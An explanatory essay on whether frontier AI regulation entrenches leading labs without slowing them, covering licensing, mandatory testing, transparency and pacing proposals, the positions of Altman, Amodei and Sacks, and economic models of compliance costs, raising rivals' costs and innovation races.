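# Whether frontier AI regulation entrenches leading labs rather than slowing them

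## The argument and the two claims inside it

Frontier AI regulation means laws, some in force and many only proposed, that apply to the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that build them. Supporters want these laws to lower the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks, or that people lose control of it. Critics often reply that the laws will mostly protect the companies they target. They argue that only big developers can afford to comply, so those developers end up with fewer rivals and carry on as fast as before. Many critics also suspect regulatory capture, in which regulation is steered towards the regulated industry's interests and away from the public's.

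### Who competes at the frontier

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The leading labs, which economists would call incumbents, are the few companies that make those models, at the end of 2026 chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Challengers, such as the French company Mistral, already train large models but lag behind the leading labs. Entrants do not yet train large models but might start. Training is the long computing run that fixes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary of a 2023 white paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager expected a frontier model to need hundreds of millions of dollars or more in computing power alone.

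An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A small company can use one to sell AI products without paying to train its own. Open-weight models also complicate enforcement, because the developer cannot recall the copies. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, compares them to pirate radio, which is weaker than licensed stations but cheap to set up and good enough to reach an audience.

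### Four kinds of rule

People who argue about "AI regulation" are often arguing about different instruments, and the instrument matters a good deal to who pays.

A transparency law makes developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but does not require them to get permission for anything. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei lists three American examples that the company supported: SB 53 in California, RAISE in New York and SB 315 in Illinois.

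Mandatory testing goes further. In the version Amodei proposes there, a qualified third party would test every model above a set amount of training compute for the dangers of cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research, which could speed up the other three. The government could block or deter a release if the results were bad enough.

Licensing forbids an activity until a regulator gives permission. Wheeler calls a licence "an act of exclusion" because anyone without one may not take part. A licence can be required to release a model or, more drastically, to develop one, in which case a company needs approval before it has anything to sell. Licensing differs only slightly from mandatory testing, which lets a developer go ahead unless the government objects. But Amodei takes the Federal Aviation Administration as his model for testing, and that agency must certify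 an airliner before it can carry passengers in the United States.

Speed limits, the newest kind, set a waiting period or a cap on capability gains. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes two proposals that the heads of leading labs made on November 30, 2026. Amodei suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with labs proving their safeguards before they cross each one. A third design, from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, would cap the risk itself. Outside assessors would estimate the danger from a company's work, and the company would have to keep it below, say, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. None of these is a permanent stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says pacing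 means taking enough time to make models safe and let outsiders confirm it, while training continues.

### The argument, step by step

Put as premises and conclusions, the critics' case looks like this:

1. Most of the cost of obeying a frontier rule is fixed. A safety team, an audit and a set of lawyers cost about the same whether the developer sells a little or a lot.
2. The leading labs can absorb that cost.
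3. Challengers and entrants cannot, or can do so only by giving up money they need for training.
4. So fewer companies compete, and the leading labs' advantage grows.
5. The leading labs themselves keep building at the same pace, or a faster one.

A hypothetical example shows why the early steps of the argument persuade people. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). At that rate, the company takes in $10 million in about 80 minutes. A start-up with $20 million in annual sales would spend half its revenue on compliance.

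But it may be better to compare the $10 million with the cost of a training run than with revenue. A company has to pay for a run before it can compete at the frontier, and $10 million is at most a tenth of the cost of a run of $100 million or more. *Ninety-five theses on AI*, a list of short policy claims, says that testing and disclosure for runs of that size are no meaningful barrier to entry relative to the cost of compute. This reply works only if the rule exempts everyone below that size, so step 3 depends heavily on the coverage threshold, the level of compute, spending or revenue above which a rule applies.

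Step 4 also doesn't follow automatically from the first three. Kahn grants that big restaurant chains comply with food-safety rules more easily than family businesses do, but points out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison favors the case for regulation, since opening a restaurant costs far less than opening an AI lab. Still, it shows that large firms can have a cost advantage without driving smaller ones out of business.

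Step 5 is the weakest. If a lab can pay for an audit, the price won't slow it down, but the rule might slow it in another way, such as by making it wait. The claim that the lab will move faster also needs its own mechanism. Jeremy Howard offers one in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023): better AI helps to build better AI, so companies with full access to the strongest models can improve them faster than anyone else can. Yet he also predicts that centralisation will reduce innovation. The two predictions are compatible if the leaders pull away from everyone else while the field as a whole slows, but then the frontier might speed up or slow down.

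### Where the dispute began

The argument took its present shape on May 16, 2023, when Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Asked what he would do first, he proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023). The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, had opened the session by asking for mandatory testing, disclosure of known risks and access for independent researchers, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). The criticism that followed focused on Altman's licensing proposal.

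In Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI ‘Licenses’*, the computer scientist Mark Riedl worried that OpenAI and Google could use licensing rules to slow down rivals who lacked the money and lawyers to comply. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, told the Washington Examiner that start-ups might have neither the time nor the money for the legal process. In *The thing about AI I am worried about*, the economist Joshua Gans called a licence about as classic a restriction on entry as there is, and added that antitrust law could not be used against it because the government would supply it. He also thought licensing could restrict entry by encouraging acquisitions, because a promising start-up can avoid the licensing process by selling itself to a company that already holds a licence.

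Sam Altman told senators that oversight should focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own, according to GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023). DP Tribune's *Should AI development require a license* quotes him writing afterwards that "regulatory capture is bad" and that regulators should leave models below the threshold alone. The Verge reported that he also said he did not want to slow down start-ups and open-source projects, but that "We still need them to comply with things."

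The white paper that Anderljung and colleagues summarise gave the exemption a firmer basis that summer. It argued that because frontier models cost so much, rules for them would affect only a handful of rich companies and place few or no burdens on anyone else. The summary discloses that some of the white paper's co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and it calls readers' suspicion "healthy". The white paper also listed regulatory capture among the unsolved problems. Howard argued in his essay, written as a reply, that a licence to develop frontier models makes newcomers ask permission to match the state of the art and lets an unelected board choose who may. A high threshold does not answer that objection, because Howard is concerned with newcomers who are about to cross it.

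Not all the established companies wanted licensing. IBM told the White House that it would be "an enormous obstacle", according to Axios' *Battle brewing over AI licensing* (2023), and IBM and Google preferred to divide oversight among existing agencies.

### Two outcomes, four combinations

Steps 4 and 5 are different claims. Entrenchment means that a rule increases the leading labs' advantage over challengers and entrants. Frontier pace is how fast the best models become more capable, whoever builds them. A rule can change either one without changing the other, as four hypothetical rules show.

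| | The frontier slows | The frontier does not slow |
|---|---|---|
| **The leading labs' advantage grows** | A licensing agency takes a year over every application. Leading labs sit idle between models; start-ups run out of money before their first approval. | Every developer, whatever its size, must buy the same $10 million audit. Leading labs pay and release on schedule; small developers give up. |
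| **The leading labs' advantage does not grow** | Only the most capable models must wait 90 days before they help to build a successor. Leading labs lose time and challengers catch up. | Only companies with very high revenue must publish their safety procedures. The rule delays nobody and keeps nobody out. |

The critics' full argument puts frontier regulation in the top right cell, where it entrenches the leading labs without slowing them. For anyone who worries about AI risk, that is the worst outcome, because the public gets less competition and no extra time. The top left cell is harder to judge, since someone who fears catastrophe might accept a more concentrated industry in exchange for a slower one. In the bottom left cell, regulation slows the leading labs without entrenching them, but the delay ends if challengers catch up and the rule does not bind them when they do, because they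 then become the frontier.

Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, made the claim about pace in 2023, largely without the claim about entrenchment. She told The Verge that a licence could become a box-ticking exercise, after which companies would "proceed with business as usual". Wheeler's experience at the FCC led him to a different conclusion. He judged spectrum licences anti-competitive and also anti-innovative, since protected companies had less reason to improve. If that applied to AI, licensing would entrench the leading labs and also slow the frontier, though by making the labs complacent.

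David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology and the best-known critic in Washington, has made both claims. He made the entrenchment claim on November 30, 2026, when he dismissed Amodei's latest proposals as regulatory capture. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote in a post that VandeHei and Allen quote, adding that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. In August he had said that a "DMV for AI", named after the American offices that issue driving licences, would create long queues for approval and handicap the United States against China, as Kahn reports. Such queues would slow American labs, so this complaint belongs in the left-hand column of the table, at least until Chinese developers take over the frontier. In October, however, he allowed that some ideas in a bill he attributed to Anthropic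 "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", in a post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces.

Amodei's claim belongs in the bottom left cell. In a post of August 2026, he wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies while advantaging smaller competitors". He pointed to the exemptions for smaller companies in California's bills, to tests that are stricter for frontier models than for those behind them, and to his preferred form of pacing, which would restrain the best models but not those catching up. He added that AI concentrates power anyway, because capability depends so much on compute. Amodei runs a company that would be subject to these rules, and he describes what the proposals are meant to do, which may differ from what they would do. He and Sacks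 are closer than their tone suggests. Both accept that some rules could be sensible if they reached only the frontier, but they disagree about whether the proposed rules are that narrow.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Economic theory explains the conditions under which a fixed cost keeps competitors out, but not how large that cost is in AI. It is less helpful for predicting how fast the leading labs will advance, because a leader with fewer rivals has more money for research but less reason to spend it. Only measurement can show which effect is larger.

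Statistical studies of other regulated industries measure the effects of rules, and some make a good comparison between companies that a rule covered and similar ones that it did not. But most cover ordinary businesses, few of which face entry costs of hundreds of millions of dollars before regulation. These studies are much more relevant to step 4 than to step 5. Histories of industries that need permission to operate are closer to licensing, and they can show how a regulator's habits change over decades, as Wheeler's account of the FCC does. There are few such histories, though, and they can't show how an industry such as broadcasting would have developed without licences.

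The text of an AI law specifies who must comply, and cost estimates give a rough figure for what compliance will cost. Together they are the most direct test of steps 1 to 3. They are a poor guide to behaviour, because they don't show how many founders decided to build something else because of the law, and there is no record of companies that were never started.

Lobbying records show what companies ask for in public, which is evidence about their motives rather than a rule's effects. A lab can support a rule for selfish reasons and still be slowed by it, or support one in good faith and end up with fewer rivals.

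Market data are the most direct evidence of outcomes, because they show how far challengers trail the leading labs and how quickly the best models improve. But it is hard to tell which changes the rules caused, because the rules are new and the price of compute, the supply of chips and AI's own contribution to AI research have all changed during the same few years. If Amodei is right that the technology concentrates power without any help from regulators, a widening lead would not show that the rules were responsible. The rules could also be helping the leading labs even if their lead narrows, since it might have narrowed faster without them.

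## Economic theory: when compliance costs keep competitors out

Steps 1 to 4 of the critics' argument amount to a claim about entry, and economists have a standard way to test such claims. A company compares the operating profit it expects from a venture with what it must spend to get in. A fixed compliance cost adds to the spending. If V is the expected operating profit, K the cost of entry and F the fixed compliance cost over the same years, the company enters only if

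V > K + F

For a frontier lab, K is mostly the cost of computing power and researchers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same test, without F, to a developer deciding whether to launch a rival to an established model.

A fixed cost therefore keeps out only companies whose expected profit lies between K and K + F. A company that expects more will enter anyway, and one that expects less would have stayed out even without the rule. The harm to competition depends on how large F is compared with K, and on how many potential entrants expect a profit close to K.

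### Who notices $10 million

If compliance again costs a hypothetical $10 million a year, a hypothetical lab with annual revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.02% of that revenue on it. A hypothetical entrant that has raised $2 billion to reach the frontier would spend 0.5% of its funds each year. The start-up with $20 million in sales would, as before, spend half its revenue.

The entrant has no revenue yet, so its money has to cover every year it expects to operate. If that is four years, F is $40 million and K is about $2 billion. The rule then deters it only if it expected to make between $2 billion and $2.04 billion, and nobody can forecast an AI company's profits that precisely. The start-up, with an operating margin of 20%, makes $4 million a year, so it can't pay a $10 million bill from its profits.

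A fixed cost of this size would therefore seriously harm small companies if the rule covered them, but would hardly affect a well-funded frontier entrant. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which discusses requiring developers to submit a structured argument that a model is safe, makes the same point as the 2023 white paper, that such a rule would reach only companies able to pay. The harder cases are companies in between, such as a specialist developer with $50 million to spend, which would lose a fifth of it every year if the coverage threshold were low enough to include it.

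A rule can also hurt small companies through their customers. Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker (2011), in *Privacy Regulation and Market Structure*, modelled a law that makes every website ask for consent before using a visitor's data. In the model, one large site covers every topic fairly well and a specialist covers one topic better. Consenting takes the same effort at each site, however much a visitor uses it. Visitors may make that effort for the site that serves most of their interests but not for the specialist, which is then left with less profitable, untargeted advertising. Suppose the specialist would cost $2 million to start and would earn $3 million with the data but only $1.8 million without it. The law would then keep the specialist from starting, even though it treats both companies alike and charges neither. Something similar could happen in AI if a bank had to vet the safety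 documents of every model supplier it used, since vetting one general supplier takes less work than vetting six specialists.

### How many companies fit

The entry condition also determines how many companies a market can hold. Each newcomer takes customers from the others and pushes prices down, so profit per company falls as the number of companies rises. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, write π(n) for the profit that each of n companies makes before fixed costs. If T is the total fixed cost per company, K and F together, the market holds n companies when

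π(n) > T ≥ π(n + 1)

Suppose each company would make $2.25 billion before fixed costs in a market of three, $1.44 billion in a market of four and $1 billion in a market of five. If fixed costs are $1.2 billion per company, four companies survive and a fifth stays out. Adding $10 million in compliance costs for each company wouldn't drive any of them out, because each has $240 million to spare. But if fixed costs had started at $1.435 billion, the same $10 million would have driven one out. A small cost therefore usually removes no competitors but occasionally removes one. In an industry with three or four leading labs, that would be a third or a quarter of them.

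### Gaining from a rule that costs money

The leading labs may gain from the rule as well as tolerate it. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) compared two ways for a large company to reduce competition. It can cut prices until its rivals give up, losing money in the meantime, or it can raise their costs. Raising their costs requires no initial loss and works even if the rivals stay, because companies with higher costs produce less, which lets the price rise. Regulation is one of their examples, since a mandatory product standard may shut rivals out while costing the dominant company almost nothing.

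Their model has one dominant company and a fringe of small ones. The dominant company profits from a costly rule if, at its original level of output,

Δp > ΔAC

where Δp is the increase in the price it can charge and ΔAC is the increase in its own average cost. Suppose it sells 100 units at $10 each and they cost it $6 each, for a profit of $400. A rule adds 50 cents to its own unit cost and $2 to its rivals'. They cut back, and the price rises to $11. The dominant company now makes $450, although it too pays for the rule.

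In Salop and Scheffman (1986), *Cost-Raising Strategies*, the price increase has an explicit formula. Let a be the strictness of the rule, D(p) the total demand at price p, S(p, a) the amount the rivals supply, and x and C the dominant company's output and total cost. A slightly stricter rule pays if

(∂S/∂a) ÷ (∂D/∂p − ∂S/∂p) > (∂C/∂a) ÷ x

The left-hand fraction is positive because its numerator and denominator are both negative. It is large when the rule makes rivals cut output sharply, and when neither rivals nor buyers respond much to price changes.

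Even if a rule raises rivals' costs more than a dominant company's own, the company gains nothing if buyers go elsewhere when the price rises. People often leave out this condition when they summarize the theory. In AI, buyers can switch to an open-weight model that the rule doesn't cover, so a leading lab has less to gain from a rule that burdens only its covered competitors.

Companies can also gain from a fixed cost that they pay in full, so the short version is wrong here too. A fixed cost doesn't change what it costs a rival to serve one more customer, so it raises prices only if it drives a company out. In the market of four, each company was making $240 million after fixed costs of $1.2 billion. A rule that adds $240 million to everyone's fixed costs drives out the fourth company, and the other three then make $810 million each, which is $2.25 billion minus fixed costs of $1.44 billion.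 Hviid and Olczak prove that a company gains from a cost just high enough to exclude one rival whenever each additional competitor reduces profits by less than the one before, which is true of most standard models of competition among a few companies. The company behind the rule can gain even if it pays more than its rivals or is less efficient than the one it excludes.

A leading lab's willingness to bear a rule's cost is therefore weak evidence that the rule hurts it. But the lab gains in this way only if the cost is high enough to drive or keep a rival out. If every frontier company can afford to comply, they all pay a little more and face the same competition as before. A fixed cost would normally have to be far above $10 million a year to exclude a rival with $2 billion.

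How often companies manage this in practice is less clear. Coate and Kleit, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, checked the theory against two well-known antitrust cases and found that neither case met its requirements. They accepted that the method is valid in theory but judged its practical uses "extremely limited".

### Waiting, doubt and permission

Rules can impose costs other than fees. The table below uses the same entrant, which needs $2 billion before it can sell anything, and assumes its investors want a return of 20% a year. The middle column gives the profit it must expect, if all goes well and on the original schedule, for entry to be worthwhile. All the figures are illustrative.

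| Rule | Profit the entrant needs | Effect on a lab earning $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | $2.00 billion | None |
| Fixed cost of $10 million a year for four years | $2.04 billion | Costs 0.02% of revenue |
| Levy of 1% of revenue, with operating profit at 40% of revenue | $2.05 billion | Costs $500 million a year |
| 10% risk that a court closes the business after the money is gone | $2.22 billion | Puts one product at risk while others keep selling |
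| One-year wait between training and release | $2.40 billion | Delays the new model while older ones keep selling |
| 80% chance of a licence, decided after training | $2.50 billion | Puts the new model at risk while older ones keep selling |

The proportional cost does the least to entrench the leading lab. The entrant pays about as much as it would under the fixed fee, but the leading lab pays fifty times as much. An established company also has little reason to lobby for such a cost. Hviid and Olczak note that raising costs that grow with output is typically unprofitable for a company unless its rivals' costs rise by more than its own.

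Delay harms an entrant more than the small share of rules that cause it suggests. The $2.40 billion covers only the investors' lost time. A company that spends $1 billion a year on staff and rented computers would also spend another $1 billion during the wait, half of what it raised. A leading lab, meanwhile, keeps earning money from its previous model. A delay that applied only to the most capable models would instead put leading labs at a disadvantage.

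Legal uncertainty deters investors. If they can't tell whether a vague rule covers a company, or how a court will interpret it, they discount the company's expected profits or don't invest. An established lab can hire specialist lawyers and spread the risk over many products. A clear rule can therefore sometimes make entry easier, even though complying with it costs money. In the table, an entrant would rather pay the $10 million a year than face a 10% risk of closure.

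Permission can entrench most of all, because it combines the other costs with the chance of a refusal. If s is the probability of approval and the company has already spent K and F when the regulator decides, the entry condition becomes

sV > K + F

With s at 80%, the required profit rises by a quarter. But the ranking in the table depends on the figures assumed. If the regulator approves 99% of applications, the entrant needs $2.02 billion, and a one-month wait raises the requirement to about $2.03 billion, so either would do less harm than the $10 million fee. However, the entrant and its potential funders can't know in advance how the regulator will behave.

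The timing of the application also matters. If the company needs the licence before it starts a large training run, a refusal costs it far less, because it hasn't yet spent K. But it then has to persuade the regulator and its investors with nothing to show them, while a leading lab can point to the models it has already released.

Such a regulator can favour large companies without being corrupt. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, asks whether an agency can protect larger companies even when the industry hasn't captured it. He treats approval as a repeated decision by a regulator who, under changing political pressure, chooses whether to approve now or wait to learn more. This could favour established companies, for example, because a regulator who has already reviewed several of a company's models knows more about its next one than about a new company's first, and may have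 good reason to take longer over the newcomer's.

### What can keep the market open

The simplest remedy is to exempt smaller companies, which sets F to zero for them. But a growing company faces the whole cost at once when it crosses the threshold, which is where Howard worried about newcomers. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) point out in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that computing gets cheaper every year, so poorer companies can gradually afford to reach a threshold set only in computing operations. Some proposals therefore apply only when a model exceeds both a compute limit and a spending limit.

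Besides saving a newcomer a fee, an exemption can help it compete on performance. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models an established company that has to meet a stricter safety standard than a new one, because the public and regulators watch it more closely. Each company divides its training data between making its model useful and making it safe, and the two aims conflict. Because its standard is looser, the new company can match the established one's performance with a limited amount of data, even if the established one has unlimited data.

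With settings based on language models, the data the newcomer needs at first grows in proportion to the established company's data set. Later it grows more slowly, with a sixteenfold increase for the established company requiring only an eightfold increase for the newcomer, and eventually it stops growing. These results depend on the gap between the two safety standards. Halving that gap means the newcomer needs roughly eight times as much data, and more than that once the gap is small. The model is a kind of linear regression with no price for compute, so these numbers don't carry over to real labs. But it describes how a rule that worsens the leaders' products makes it easier for others to compete, which the critics' argument leaves out.

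Disclosure rules can help rivals too, if they force the leader to publish something that makes switching easier. But in a model by Xu and colleagues, the established developer may charge a low fee at first to keep its business customers for later. If the law requires so much openness that the developer can't keep them, it raises the fee, and customers can end up worse off even though a rival model has become easier to adopt. This result concerns technical resources that others can reuse. Publishing the safety procedures that transparency laws require would help a competitor much less.

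For companies that a rule does cover, the government or the industry can arrange for them to share fixed costs. If $8 million of the $10 million pays for a testing team, and twenty developers instead split the cost of one $8 million testing centre, each developer's total cost falls from $10 million to $2.4 million. Private suppliers can offer the same saving by selling compliance as a service.

Automation may lower compliance costs. O'Keefe and Frazier, who say they usually disagree about regulating AI, agree that AI systems will be able to do much of the work that AI laws require, including testing models for weaknesses, compiling transparency reports, watching for security incidents and writing to regulators. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, expect cheaper compliance to remove a barrier to entering markets. They describe one program that inspects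 an AI system for breaches and another that repairs them. They leave open how to verify information from an untrusted supplier, such as the source of its training data, when the inspecting program can't examine the data directly.

O'Keefe and Frazier also propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a law until cheap compliance tools exist. Their sample clause would delay a law against exporting dangerous models until there is a tool for determining whether the law covers a model. The tool would need false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each, cost at most $10,000 per model, and be available to every covered company on fair terms. This would cap the cost for everyone, whereas a coverage threshold exempts companies that can't pay without lowering the cost for the rest. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that a dangerous capability may arrive before the tool does.

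Automation cannot shorten a waiting period, guard a data centre or replace a test that needs human judgement. It therefore reduces costs that a funded entrant could already pay, but it doesn't reduce delay, which is one of the more damaging burdens in the table. O'Keefe and Frazier also warn that a few suppliers of compliance tools could charge high prices, which would again favour companies with more money. They suggest that regulators approve such tools only if several suppliers compete. If the best tools run on the leading labs' models, a challenger might have to buy compliance services from the labs it is competing with.

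Finally, a rule can raise V as well as F. Buyers can't easily judge an AI product before using it, so they tend to choose a name they know. A reliable test result would give an unknown company something to show them, and the rule would help that company whenever the extra profit from new customers exceeded the cost of complying. It is less clear whether small companies would keep that profit. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, studied policies that make companies compete harder on quality when they build products on someone else's model. In their analysis, consumers and the model's owner always gained, but the companies building the products earned less, plausibly because they had to spend more on adapting the model, a service the owner sells.

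Trust also requires tests that measure actual safety. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a vendor that meets the visible minimum customers require but does less about actual harm, because nobody can check. In the paper's worked example, harm occurs 37% of the time when customers find it hard to switch and there are no independent audits. Making it easier to switch reduces that to 27%, and adding strong independent audits reduces it to zero. Without such audits, careful and careless vendors can hold the same certificate, so a certificate gives buyers no more reason to try an unfamiliar supplier.

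## Economic theory: whether fewer competitors means slower progress

A rule could drive companies out if their expected earnings no longer covered the cost of entering and complying. In step 5 of their argument, critics claim that when this happens, the leading labs continue at the same speed or faster. Economists have argued for more than eighty years about whether companies with fewer rivals invent more or less. Losing a rival changes how much a leading lab gains from a better model. It may also free chips, researchers and money for the lab to use, an effect that most of the older theory leaves out.

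### What a monopolist gains from a better product

Arrow (1962), in *Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared what a cost-saving invention is worth to a monopolist with what it is worth to an outside inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. If the invention raises the monopolist's profit from P to P′, the monopolist gains only P′ − P. The inventor has no earlier profit to give up and, if the saving is large enough, collects all of P′ in royalties.

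A hypothetical monopolist earns $4 billion a year from its current model and would earn $10 billion from a better one. The better model would therefore add $6 billion a year to the monopolist's earnings, but $10 billion to those of an outsider who could take the whole market. If building it costs the equivalent of $8 billion a year, only the outsider would build it.

Arrow also showed that the monopolist's disadvantage is proportionally largest for small improvements. If a better model would earn $100 billion, a monopolist already earning $4 billion would gain $96 billion and an outsider $100 billion, so the existing profit would hardly affect the monopolist's decision. The theory may therefore be a decent guide to ordinary yearly upgrades but a poor one to a race for AI that could do most human work.

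The result also assumes that only the monopolist can invent. Arrow defined monopoly by barriers to entry, and considered a temporary lead that newcomers can still overturn closer to competition. His monopoly case would fit a market where a licensing agency approved one lab and refused all others much better than it fits three labs that keep overtaking one another.

Arrow was also writing about cheaper ways to make an existing product. For new products, *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that the ranking can reverse. In one version of its model, a company that sells the old product gains more from adding a new one than a separate company would, if and only if the new product is better. A plausible reason is that a single owner can avoid price competition between the two products. Labs often sell a new frontier model alongside their older ones, so the reversal could apply to them.

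The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that companies pay for research because they hope to win market power, and that big firms that already have some of it speed up technical progress. Arrow accepted part of this. Research is risky and hard to insure, but a corporation with many small projects can act as its own insurer, and a monopolist may keep more of what its inventions earn. However, Arrow also wanted a field to begin with a wide variety of studies, while nobody knows which will work. If each lab mostly backs its own favourite approach, having fewer labs reduces the number of approaches tried.

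The data haven't settled whether fewer competitors means slower progress. Gayle (2001) found that more concentrated industries innovate more when patents are weighted by how often they are cited, and attributed the lack of evidence for this in other studies of the time to their use of simple patent counts.

### The number of rivals and the distance between them

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, modelled research as a race for one prize. Each of n identical companies invests an amount x at the start, which buys it a success rate of h(x) per year, and the first to succeed takes the prize. With more rivals, each company is less likely to win and so invests less. But there are more of them, and under a mild stability condition this second effect is stronger. The expected wait for the first success is

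1 ÷ (n × h(x))

and it gets shorter as n rises.

Suppose three labs each have a success rate of 20% a year. Their combined rate is 60%, so the expected wait is 20 months. If one drops out, the other two invest more because the prize is now easier to win. If the discount rate is 10% a year and a lab's success rate is proportional to the square root of its spending, each remaining lab spends about 18% more and reaches a rate of just under 22%. The expected wait grows to about 28 months.

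Removing a competitor slows this race much only if that competitor had a real chance of winning. Losing a start-up with a success rate of 1% a year would lower the combined rate from 61% to 60% and delay the first success by about ten days. Most of the companies that a fixed compliance cost excludes are probably of this kind. Loury also assumed that each company's luck was independent of the others', but if every lab is stuck on the same problem, a tenth lab adds little. Even leaving safety aside, the fastest race isn't the best one, because too many companies enter and they duplicate each other's work.

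*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) argued that the effect of competition on innovation depends on how close the competitors are. Companies that are neck and neck innovate to escape each other. A company far behind has less reason to innovate, because fierce competition would leave it little profit even if it caught up. As competition intensifies, gaps between leaders and followers widen and this discouraging effect becomes the stronger one, so innovation first rises and then falls, in an inverted U. An earlier version (2002) compared these predictions with British companies' patents in the United States and found a good match.

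"Competition" in that work means how hard companies compete for customers, not how many companies there are. If three closely matched labs lose a distant challenger, they may compete as hard as before. A rule that let the three stop competing with each other would probably slow them. But on the far side of the inverted U, where competition is so fierce that laggards have given up, easing it would speed up innovation.

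### Races in which every lab can lose

The older models have a winner and some losers, but no disaster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, added one. Each of n teams has a random level of skill between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and the less safety it chose, the likelier it is to cause a disaster. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the probability of disaster is

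1 − μ ÷ (e × n)

where e measures how much a team minds losing to another. With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

More teams also raise the risk when all teams know each other's skill. When each team knows only its own, extra teams can raise or lower the risk. They lower it if skill matters much more than corner-cutting, because a skilled team is then more likely to win, and skilled teams take fewer chances. Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge. However, their model doesn't include time, so it shows how the number of teams affects caution but not how it affects the pace of frontier progress.

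Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, does put dates on the race. The model covers a takeoff period that starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Arriving sooner improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the danger by at least

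Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the effect of a month's lead on the odds of winning, and π the prize as a share of the industry's total value. Both terms grow with N, the first because each lab counts only its own share, 1/N, of the danger its speed adds, and the second because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from.

| Labs | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
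|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In Gan's model, losing one lab of three lengthens the takeoff by almost ten months. The figures are illustrative rather than a forecast, because Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and chose κ so that three labs would spend half their compute on research.

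The result also depends on Gan's assumption that the industry's total danger at a given pace is the same however many labs there are, so a lab in a smaller field is responsible for more of it. Under this assumption, two labs demand a 5.0% cut in danger for each month of delay and three demand 8.3%. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the same equations give about 7.5% for two labs, much closer to the figure for three. Fear of catastrophe is also the only thing that slows labs down in this model, so labs that saw little danger would have little reason to wait, however few of them there were.

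Some rivals may even slow the race. Halving κ, so that arriving first matters half as much, lengthens the three-lab takeoff from 18 months to 29.4. If every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would all slow to the pace of the common limit. Real open-weight releases come late and leave a lot out, but a challenger that gives away a model nearly as good as the best still reduces what a leading lab gains from being first. A rule that drove such challengers out could make the remaining labs race harder.

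Competition can also affect when companies release a product. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes companies that deploy AI too early in order to be first, and others that delay to learn from a rival's experiments.

### Where the chips would go

In Gan's model, each lab has its own compute, which does not pass to the remaining labs if it leaves the race. The model therefore omits the effect predicted by critics who expect resources to consolidate behind the leaders.

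In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that share a fixed pool of resources, with each dividing its share between speed and safety. More companies still mean more total speed, because each devotes a larger part of its share to reaching AGI first. By the same logic, if some companies left and the rest took over all their resources, the field could still slow down. That result depends on how the remaining companies use the extra resources, which in this model can go only to speed or safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each company more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward.

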